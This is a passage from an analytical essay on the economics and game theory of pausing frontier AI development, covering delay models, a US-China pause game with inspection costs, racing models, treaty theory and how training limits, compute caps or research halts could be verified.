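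Häggström also doubts the model's assumptions about what people want. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but Bostrom also points out that few people would risk their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. When Bostrom accounts for this by giving later years less weight, the best delay for a 20 percent risk in the table's last column rises from zero to 1.1 years.

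Häggström also objects that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A calculation of average life expectancy cannot settle this, because some people would bear the risk without wanting to take it. The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people have more time to wait.

On LessWrong, a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that people would quote it as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom answered that he considers the interests of existing people only one part of ethics, but one worth studying separately. Read that way, his model describes a loss to existing people that supporters of a pause should count, but it does not show that this loss outweighs the benefits of a pause.

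### Learning before adopting

A delay can be worthwhile even if it does nothing to make AI safer, as long as people learn how dangerous AI is. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied this kind of problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In Jones's summary, it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and harms if the harms are irreversible. A country that waits can still adopt the technology later, but it may be unable to undo the harm from adopting too early.

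Jones's model shows how valuable it could be to learn whether AI is safe before using it. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 percent risk of extinction, and that a year of research would reveal which. The average risk is 5 percent, close to the cutoff at a *θ* of 2, so using AI now and never using it are about equally good. Waiting a year and using AI only if it is safe raises welfare by about 2.5 percent, roughly 13 times the loss from a year's delay.

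Real tests would be less conclusive, so Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. These tests can identify a very dangerous system fairly well but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. His planner launches sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which works better than fixing the delay in advance.

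Which stage of AI development to delay also depends on how people learn about the dangers. If researchers need frontier models to discover those dangers, a ban on training stops them from learning. A rule that allows training but delays release would then give them more information at a lower cost.

### When faster growth lowers total risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell reach almost the opposite conclusion about speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", rich enough to build very dangerous technologies but not yet rich enough to spend much on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period.

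In their model, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, the yearly chance of extinction is proportional to *C*^*ε* × *x*^*β*, where *C* is consumption and *x* is the share of output that people consume instead of spending on safety. Growth raises the danger by increasing *C*. But as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they spend a larger share of output on safety, which lowers *x*. Humanity survives in the long run only if *x* falls towards zero fast enough.

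Faster growth can lower the total risk of extinction by shortening the time people are exposed to it. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent a year until people are ten times richer and can afford to remove it. At 2 percent growth, that takes 115 years and the total risk is 10.9 percent. At 10 percent growth, it takes 23 years and the total risk is 2.3 percent. If AI provides the faster growth, this path is safer only if AI's own one-time extinction risk is below about 9 percent.

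This example's assumptions favor faster development. Growiec and Prettner's rough figures for natural disasters, nuclear war and engineered pandemics imply a yearly risk below 0.1 percent. Even at 0.1 percent, a one-year pause adds only about 0.1 percentage points of risk from these other causes, so it makes people safer overall if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that.

The argument for speed is much stronger against a pause that lasts for generations than against a short one, because the other dangers add up over time. The argument also assumes that governments and companies use their greater wealth to protect people. If they race each other and neglect safety, faster growth brings the dangers sooner without the added protection.

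## When two rivals would both accept the cost

A single planner could decide on a pause by comparing its cost with the danger it removes. The United States and China would each have to make that comparison and also guess what the other will do. A pause can be good for both countries and still fail because either would do better by cheating. Both will join freely only if each is better off inside the agreement than outside it, after paying for the inspections that keep the other honest (the participation condition). An estimate of lost growth covers one part of that comparison.

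Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out the condition for a leading country and a follower six months behind it.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

A country that pauses alone gives up AI's benefits and also loses ground to its rival. In Gan's scenario, the leader is six months ahead when it stops, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up because its progress slows as the gap closes. At first, about 81 percent of that progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, but there is gradually less left to learn. The six and 12 months are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the 81 percent is derived from them.

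Twelve months is therefore about the longest the leader can pause alone without falling behind. If it spends that year on safety research, the risk of a global catastrophe is 29 percent, compared with 80 percent if both countries race. If the follower pauses too, the risk is 27 percent. The follower's participation adds little safety in the first year, but it protects the leader's position and makes a longer pause possible. The risk is 7 percent after a joint pause of 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36.

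These figures assume that the danger ends when one country completes the takeoff period, for example because its AI can then keep the other country's AI from doing harm. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower also completes the period, the leader's lone pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, and a joint 24-month pause leaves it at 79 percent.

The world can become less safe if only the leader slows down. In Gan's scenario, a monthly ceiling on risk, one of the options for pacing a single company, raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. A rule that companies do their research with older models raises it to 87 percent. Both rules lower the risk from the leader's own AI, but they delay the leader mainly late in the takeoff period, when AI is most dangerous. This lets the follower catch up, and its AI is just as powerful as the leader's but less safe. The global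 risk falls to 41 percent if the leader instead spreads the delay more evenly by giving 5 percent of its compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout.

Gan assumes that the follower races whatever the leader does. Pausing alone would cost less if the rival slowed down in response. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to a UChicago Harris summary of their work (2026), one company's believable commitment to move cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that when one state races, its opponent becomes more likely to race. A government could not safely rely on a rival slowing down in response without a way to check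 that it had.

### The four payoffs

Gan represents the choice as a game in which each country either pauses or advances. The table shows what a country receives.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting) |
| Country advances | 3.2 (unanswered breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

Each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. It expects half of that control if both countries pause or both advance AI, all of it if only it advances, and none if only its rival does. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Survival with half the control is worth 3, so each country gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance.

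All of these numbers are illustrative. Gan notes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control, so the results show how the parts of an agreement interact, not how long a real one would last.

Compared with both countries racing, pausing while the rival advances leaves a country 0.4 worse off, and pausing together leaves it 1.5 better off. Of that gain, 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from money not spent on development. But a country does better by advancing whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, it gets 3.2 from advancing and 2.5 from pausing, and if the rival advances, it gets 1.0 from advancing and 0.6 from pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring both countries race.

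### The price of deterring a cheat

Suppose inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month. Discovery helps only within the response window, the time a country has to answer a rival's secret advance before it loses its position. If inspectors find the programme in time, the other country restarts its own and both return to the race, which is worth 1.0. Otherwise, the cheat gets 3.2.

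With a response window of *w* months, the chance of escaping discovery is e^(−*mw*). Cheating then pays, on average,

3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*))

This is no better than the 2.5 from cooperating if the chance of discovery is at least 32 percent, which requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window therefore needs more intensive monitoring.

The threat to restart must also be believable, and it is in this case, because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

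Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, where *m* is the number of discoveries a month. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month. At that rate, deterrence works only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the actual window is shorter, the monitoring needed to stop cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

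A 32 percent chance of discovery removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Many governments would want better odds. With the most monitoring both countries would buy, cutting the chance of success to 20 percent would require a window of about 29 months.

### Why the example ends after month 18.9

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up secretly, more than 6.89 months. But chips keep accumulating while both countries obey the agreement, so a secret programme launched later would have more compute and reach the leader's frozen level sooner.

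| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed per month | Value of cooperation after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months by month 18.9, even though the visible gap in capability has not changed. After that, cooperation with enough monitoring is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it gets from racing, so neither will continue. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

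Growing compute lowers the economic cost of a pause by speeding up recovery afterwards, but it also makes cheating quicker and the agreement harder to keep. If the two countries also froze the compute available for research, cheating would stop getting quicker, but they would give up much of the fast recovery.

The result also depends on what counts as a successful breakout. Gan treats a country as having lost its position once its rival overtakes its frozen AI. In the scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still completes the takeoff period first, even if it waits the full 36 months before restarting. The agreement is as fragile as it appears in the example only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to attack.

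The table shows how the last month in which the agreement holds depends on other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
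| Leader would win 60 percent | 2.9 |
| Follower's own research is 42 percent as productive as the leader's, up from 13 | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never holds |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Unequal stakes shorten the agreement if the follower expects to do badly in a race. A follower that would control only 45 percent of the outcome gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to seize everything, so the critical window rises to 8.9 months. If the leader had the 45 percent instead, the agreement would last until month 25.7, because the follower, whose window is shrinking, would be less tempted.

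Rivals with similar amounts of compute have less time to react. A follower that depends on the leader's discoveries slows down as it catches up, but a follower with strong research of its own does not. If a follower with strong research has as much compute as the leader, it closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the critical window to about 3.4 months, which would let these two countries at least begin an agreement.

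A pause could thus become harder to negotiate as China's own research improves, even if the American lead stayed the same. Better security at American laboratories could make a pause easier to negotiate. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate at which the leader's discoveries spread adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time.

### Adding lost growth to the game

In Gan's published game, a pause saves money because each country spends 0.2 instead of 0.8 and the game omits the income, medicines and services that AI would have brought. The calculations in this part, which are not Gan's, add that loss.

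Let *G* be the benefit a country loses by pausing, in the same units as the payoffs. Cooperation then pays 2.5 − *G*, and its advantage over racing shrinks to 1.5 − *G*. Cheating becomes more tempting, so deterrence needs *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/(1.5 − *G*)). Each country will also pay for less monitoring, at most (1.5 − *G*)/27 discoveries a month. Dividing one by the other gives

critical window = 27 × ln(2.2/(1.5 − *G*)) / (1.5 − *G*) months

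| Benefit lost by pausing, *G* | Critical window | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 months | 11.6 |
| 0.2 | 10.9 months | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 21.3 months | Never holds |

The last column interpolates between the published catch-up times. Since the window is 12 months at the start, no agreement is possible once *G* passes about 0.24, a sixth of the original gain from cooperating. At that point each country would still be 1.26 better off in a pause than in a race, before the cost of monitoring. A planner who controlled both countries and needed no inspectors would accept any loss up to 1.5, much more than two rivals who have to monitor each other could accept.

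Halving the cost of monitoring would considerably raise the loss the two countries could accept, to about 0.55. Matched safety research makes cooperation safer, which adds about 0.1 to the value of cooperating and so offsets a *G* of about the same size.

The two rivals could lose different amounts. If only the leader lost 0.2, the agreement would last until about month 14.6. If only the follower lost 0.2, it would end at month 3.6, the same month as if both lost 0.2, because the follower's window is the one that shrinks.

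Growth is also worth less to a country that may not survive to enjoy it. In the game, the chance of survival is 60 percent in a race and 80 percent in an unanswered breakout. At those odds, the agreement could hold even if it meant giving up an AI benefit worth up to 0.36 to survivors.

The game doesn't express the loss of 0.24 in money, but its treatment of risk allows a rough conversion. One percentage point of catastrophe risk lowers a country's payoff by 1 percent of 3, or 0.03, so a loss of 0.24 is as bad as 8 points of extra risk. At the $100,000 a person per point that Jones's figures imply, this comes to $800,000 a person, more than nine years of American GDP. All the restrictions compared with Jones's figures earlier cost less than five years of GDP. A government that also cared about its strategic position would put a higher price on each point.

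That limit looks high only because the example assumes a pause cuts the risk by 30 percentage points. Governments that see less danger would accept far less lost growth. Gan tries a version in which full-speed development by the leader carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. The agreement then lasts a few days at the baseline cost of monitoring and 5.3 months at half that cost, and neither figure accounts for lost growth. So the two governments' beliefs about the risk probably matter more than whether a pause costs one year of GDP or three.

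Extremely high risk creates a different problem. In the scenario's own figures, a race carries an 80 percent risk, compared with 2.3 percent for a 36-month joint pause. If its rival cheated, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a deadly race, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made a race more survivable. The agreement therefore cannot begin until month 6.1, and it ends at month 10.4.

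### Which gains from AI make restraint harder

Large expected benefits from AI work against a pause in some cases but not others, depending on whether a country gets them by surviving, by winning or by refusing to wait. The same equations can be used to distinguish these three cases.

| Change to the example | Critical window | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
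| Survival is worth 2 instead of 1 | 4.3 months | About 31 |
| Strategic control is worth 8 instead of 4 | 8.9 months | About 11 |
| A pause loses a benefit of 0.2 | 10.9 months | About 4 |

If AI promises both countries a much better future after a pause, whichever one leads, both have more to lose in a catastrophe and restraint gets easier. Restraint gets harder if the winner stands to gain more, which makes cheating more tempting, or if waiting means losing more benefits, which makes cooperation less valuable. A forecast of very fast growth implies all three effects, so its influence on an agreement depends on how far the gains spread beyond the country that gets there first and how much of them a pause would only delay.

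### Is the race a problem of trust?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They reason that AI powerful enough to give one state a decisive military advantage would also be powerful enough to provoke a war, escape control or destroy democracy in the state that built it. A rational state would therefore prefer joint restraint even to racing alone, and would race only if it expected its rival to race.

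In their example, if both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, a state can expect 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, so verification can be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence in the other.

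Larger gains from racing make mutual restraint harder. If racing alone were worth 6 instead of 2, the state would hold back only if it saw at least a 20 percent chance that its rival was doing the same. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman would reply that the danger grows with the gains. That is plausible for a military advantage over every other state, but less so for ordinary economic gains, which a country could enjoy without threatening anyone.

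*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's forum post, argues that a country whose rival is pausing should pause too if the chance of catastrophe is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Doubling the value of winning raises it to 18 percent. The harm of losing the race does not affect the threshold, because a country that trusts its rival to pause does not expect to lose.

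Gan's example has a similar threshold. If the risk from one country advancing alone were above 34 percent, instead of the 20 percent in the example, neither country would want to cheat on a partner it trusted. If a pause also deprived each country of a benefit of 0.2, that risk would have to exceed 38 percent. So part of the disagreement between the two descriptions is about the level of risk, and lost growth makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

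Katzke and Futerman also discuss a risk that Gan leaves out of the game, which is that inspectors who check one weapon may learn about others. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering all AI would fail for this reason, since civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and AI will spread through both. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, which would need very large data centres and would not yet be part of the economy.

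A narrow treaty of that kind would also keep *G* small, because people could go on using existing AI. But its scope is harder to define in 2026 than when they wrote, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their frontier models to the public and run them for customers on the same chips they use for research.

### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He studies two countries that are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, the winner gets *V* and the loser gets nothing. Otherwise, both suffer a catastrophe and each loses *D*.

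Deploying: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The loss from a catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out. Each country deploys if *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large that loss is. Suppose deployment costs 1, has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and would cost each country 20 if it went wrong. A country deploys if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but expects to come out ahead only if it is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". For the two countries together, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 11.25.

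A larger prize never encourages restraint in this model. Raising the prize from 1 to 5 starts a race that both countries expect to leave them worse off. At 12, they still race, but their combined expected gain is positive. The size of the prize matters less if the loser gets part of it. Giving the loser a 44 percent share would raise the prize at which countries deploy from 1.25 to 11.25, the threshold that is best for both.

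Small prizes do not guarantee restraint either. A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first. If it thinks its own AI would be safe 80 percent of the time and its rival's 70 percent, then with the same numbers it would deploy AI with no economic value, just to keep the rival from deploying first.

The catastrophe doesn't affect a country's choice in Tan's model because he assumes that if the country doesn't deploy, its rival will. The model has no outcome in which both wait, so it cannot show that an agreement to wait would fail. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could calm the race while neither side is close to AGI, but he expects a sprint once one side gets close, which resembles the shrinking window in Gan's game. He also describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins and cooperation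 is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. In that model too, a bigger advantage for the winner makes restraint harder.

Companies can face the same problem. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. As Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris summary, a firm that stays out of the race suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

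Their results suggest that larger expected profits could affect safety in two opposite ways. Profits attract new competitors, and as the number of firms grows, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Profits also give each firm more money, which always speeds up AGI's expected arrival, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. If there are only a few, the extra money can make AGI safer because each firm can fund more safety work, so high revenue per firm is less of a safety concern than in a crowded industry.

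In an earlier model from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), all players choose the same level of danger even if they value the prize differently. Whether a level can last depends only on the most reckless player. If one government expected explosive growth from AI, a modest estimate of the benefits by the other would then do little to encourage restraint. Adding competitors reduces recklessness in this model, the opposite of the later result about firms, so the effect of the number of competitors depends heavily on how the race works.

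### Treaties with more than two countries

The economist Scott Barrett studied a similar problem in environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) shows that two countries in a prisoner's dilemma can always sustain full cooperation if they are patient and can see what the other does. Larger groups often cannot, especially when cooperation would be most valuable.

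Suppose each country that cooperates pays 4 and provides a benefit of 3 to every country, itself included. Five cooperating countries would each gain 11. If one drops out, the other four still gain 8 each by carrying on, so they will not abandon the agreement to punish it. Every country can see this, so only two end up cooperating. If one of those two left, the other would lose 1 by carrying on alone, so it would stop too. Each country expects this of its partner, so neither leaves.

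In general, a group of *N* countries can cooperate fully only if *N* is at most (*b* + *c*)/*d*. Here *c* is the cost of cooperating, *b* is the benefit that each cooperating country provides to those outside the agreement, and *d* is the benefit it provides to those inside. If *b* and *d* are both 1 and *c* is 149, the limit is 150 countries, but each then gains only 1.

A higher cost of pausing can bring more countries into an agreement. With three countries and a cost of 4, two of them would gain 2 each by keeping the agreement without the third, so the third can stay out without ending it. If lost growth raised the cost to 6, those two would gain nothing by keeping the agreement on their own. Their threat to abandon it if the third stayed out would then be believable, so all three would join, but each would gain 3 from full cooperation instead of 5. If the cost reached 9, no country would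 gain from the agreement.

A pause between only the United States and China avoids the difficulty of getting many countries to cooperate. It doesn't solve the problem of secret cheating, which Barrett sets aside by assuming that countries can observe one another. But as algorithms improve, more countries could eventually build dangerous AI, and each could enjoy the safety of a pause without joining it.

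The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty usually cited as a success, had unusually favourable economics. Barrett finds that the benefits of banning ozone-destroying chemicals were so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. In Gan's game, by contrast, a country would rather race if its rival is advancing. Cutting greenhouse gases is closer to Gan's game, because the country that cuts bears the cost and gets little of the benefit.

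Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must simultaneously attract members, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Achieving one or two of these is easy. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change gained many members by asking little of most of them, and Canada joined but missed its target by a wide margin. Governments could make an AI pause equally easy to sign by setting the limit above anything companies planned to build, but the pause would then have almost no economic cost and almost no effect on risk.

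## What governments could be asked to give up

An agreement meets the participation condition more easily when a country loses less by pausing, so the agreement's chances depend heavily on what negotiators ask for. Most proposals include one or more of four demands.

| Demand | What a country gives up | Estimate that fits | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Gains from AI far beyond human experts | Delay rule, from the year superintelligence would have arrived | Very little until a model exists |
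| Limit on the largest training runs | Better general-purpose models | Lost growth, minus what existing models can still supply | Size of chip clusters and whether they are training |
| Cap on total compute | Wider use of AI as well as better models | Lost AI services, or permit prices combined with the number of chips prevented | Chip production, sales and location |
| Halt to all frontier work | Better models and most of the fall in AI prices | Growth loss for as long as the halt lasts | Chips, plus the work of several thousand researchers |

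The order is only approximate, since a cap on compute set far above what companies plan to buy would cost less than a strict limit on training.

### A ban on superintelligence alone

A ban on superintelligence costs almost nothing until someone is close to building it. If that point is ten years away, a dollar lost then is worth 74 cents today at a 3 percent discount rate, or 46 cents at 8 percent. In *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence for a decade and world output still grows about 200-fold. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years, and explosive growth soon after, would estimate a cost much closer to that of a general halt.

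Such a ban is hard to enforce because inspectors cannot measure what it prohibits. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they note that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training, and any dangerous system would already exist by the time inspectors could test it.

One draft agreement treats any unauthorised AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This gives inspectors something to measure, but it also prohibits many systems that would have fallen far short of superintelligence, so people lose the benefits of those systems too.

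### A limit on the largest training runs

Under the draft, developers may train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they must submit their code and data, use only approved techniques and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft would ban training above 10^24 operations, and would also ban further training of an existing model if that further training uses more than 10^23.

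The upper limit is about a third of the computing power that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so it would rule out new models of a size that companies were already selling in 2025. Between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit by the middle of that year, and people could keep using them. The agreement's technical body could also allow larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considered safe.

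Inspectors would enforce the thresholds by tracking chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so small unmonitored clusters are of little use for breaking the rules.

Larger hidden clusters are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. At the speed they assume, 10,000 chips running for a year could perform about 300 times the permitted number of operations. Satellites alone would therefore not be enough, and the draft adds sales records, short-notice inspections and whistleblower protection.

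Scher and colleagues do not estimate how much output would be lost under their agreement. The earlier calculations for existing models suggest a loss of about 5 percent after five years on a 4 percent growth path, if those models supplied half of AI's extra growth. On the extreme path of Korinek and colleagues, the calculations suggest a loss of about 18 percent by 2030.

Verification could add to this loss. If inspectors could not determine what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. If a fifth of the chips that serve customers were switched off, Gan's formula implies that AI services would lose about 11 percent of their value. Scher and colleagues expect on-site inspectors to prevent most shutdowns until chips contain reliable monitoring devices, which might take two to five years to develop.

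### A cap on total compute

A limit on training leaves companies free to build data centres for existing models. A 2026 column in Semafor argued that current AI could support years of innovation and growth even if development stopped, but only with more data-centre capacity. A cap on total compute could prevent that expansion.

Suppose the compute that serves customers would have quadrupled each year, but a cap holds it constant. By Gan's formula, services from the same models would then be worth half as much after one year as they would have been without the cap, and a quarter as much after two. These fractions apply to the value of AI services, not to GDP.

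In return, governments would get a limit that is easier to check, because few companies can make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factories.

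Consumer devices are harder to count, but they matter only in very large numbers. Astral Codex Ten describes the concern as one buyer quietly acquiring the equivalent of 5 to 10 percent of all consumer hardware in 2026. That might become possible if production grew several-fold.

The draft agreement would let its governing council limit annual chip production to the replacement of old chips and a modest expansion, so the agreement could become a compute cap. The council would have a strong reason to use this power, since a growing stock of chips makes cheating quicker, but the added security would come at customers' expense.

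### A halt to all frontier work

The draft also restricts research, to stop better algorithms from undermining the training limit. This brings the proposal close to a complete halt. The restricted subjects include better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, alternatives to machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. Governments could ban this research or allow it under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials and climate modelling, could continue.

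Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will cause negligible damage outside AI. That seems optimistic, because the restricted research also makes AI cheaper for everyone who uses it. During a pause that stopped only frontier models, the price of a given level of capability might fall by a factor of four each year, mainly through better algorithms, reaching 1/64 of its starting level after three years. If prices instead fell 7 percent a year, as Zhu found for existing models, they would still be at about 80 percent of their starting level after three years.

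The true difference would be smaller, since companies could use chips they no longer needed for training to serve customers. But existing models would probably spread more slowly than under a limit on training alone, and they would make up for less of the lost growth.

Research is also much harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people and track where they work, which might expose a large secret programme. But a few researchers with ordinary computers could look for a new approach to AI without attracting attention.

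### Why economic integration matters

Some technologies are much harder to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology.

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections |
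| Military use is hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

If a technology's military use is hard to distinguish from its civilian use, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is also widespread, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". In their account, politics and the balance of power also affect whether states agree.

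In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the same two political scientists place AI in the dead zone. They argue that to check how a state uses a general-purpose model, inspectors would probably need to see the model's algorithms, training data and the systems that run it. This could expose both military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

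Integrating AI into the economy also raises the economic cost of limiting it. A state that gives up a specialised missile loses little civilian income, but giving up better general-purpose AI deprives software companies, banks, hospitals and laboratories of a tool they would have used. Governments whose economies depend more on AI therefore have more reason to fear both inspections and the limit itself.

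### Could governments separate superintelligence from other AI?

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about an agreement limited to superintelligence, partly because a country could protect its secrets by keeping its superintelligence data centres separate from those that run its military AI. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers learned to train superintelligence across many sites or with far less compute.

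Companies now sell their frontier models, so each new model may be both a step towards superintelligence and the next commercial product. A government cannot isolate these models from commercial demand by putting the training cluster in a separate building.

Scher and colleagues avoid part of the problem by proposing a ban on all training above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then only have to tell training from inference, not military AI from civilian AI. Telling training from inference was fairly practical with 2025 methods because training needs much faster connections between chips. The drawback is that the ban would also cover harmless civilian models.

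Even that distinction may not be enough. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not obvious that running existing AI could do much to advance superintelligence. But AI now does a large share of research at the leading laboratories, so inspectors might also have to check what finished models are being used for. That would again require the intrusive inspections that Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse.

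Vaynman and Volpe propose a much cheaper demand. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware or giving it a technical watermark. Companies might join to keep selling to governments. The agreement would barely reduce civilian output and could keep other arms agreements workable, but it would do little to reduce the risk that a commercial model escapes human control.

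### How nuclear restraint differs

Nuclear arms control limited weapons that cost governments money. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits that required each to retire more than 4,000 warheads. Warheads brought in no consumer revenue, and a smaller arsenal could free money for other uses. The 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty required most of its members to forgo nuclear weapons but let them build nuclear power stations. It has 191 parties, although India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining and North Korea left. Inspectors could visit a power station without learning much about a country's non-nuclear weapons, which made close inspection acceptable.

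A broad AI cap limits the commercial product itself, so the closest nuclear equivalent would be a treaty that restricted electricity as well as weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members access to a new civilian technology, whereas the draft AI agreement mainly promises continued use of AI they already have. A ban on superintelligence alone would be closer to the nuclear bargain, if governments could separate superintelligence from the AI people use every day.

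### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage any rival AI project that threatened to give its owner dominance. It might start with covert cyberattacks and bomb data centres if those failed. Each state would then hold back because it expected a rival to wreck its project, a standoff the paper calls mutual assured AI malfunction.

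The size of the prize affects whether such a threat works. Suppose a state gains *V* if its project succeeds and loses *L* if a rival stops it, and that holding back is worth zero. If *p* is the chance of being stopped, going ahead is worth

(1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *L*

The more a state expects to gain from AI, the more reliable a rival's sabotage has to be to deter it. The state holds back only if *p*, the rival's chance of stopping the project, is above *V*/(*V* + *L*), where *V* is the state's gain if the project succeeds and *L* is its loss if the project is stopped. If *V* and *L* are both 2, the rival needs a better than 50 percent chance of stopping the project. If *V* rises to 10 and *L* stays at 2, the rival needs more than 83 percent.

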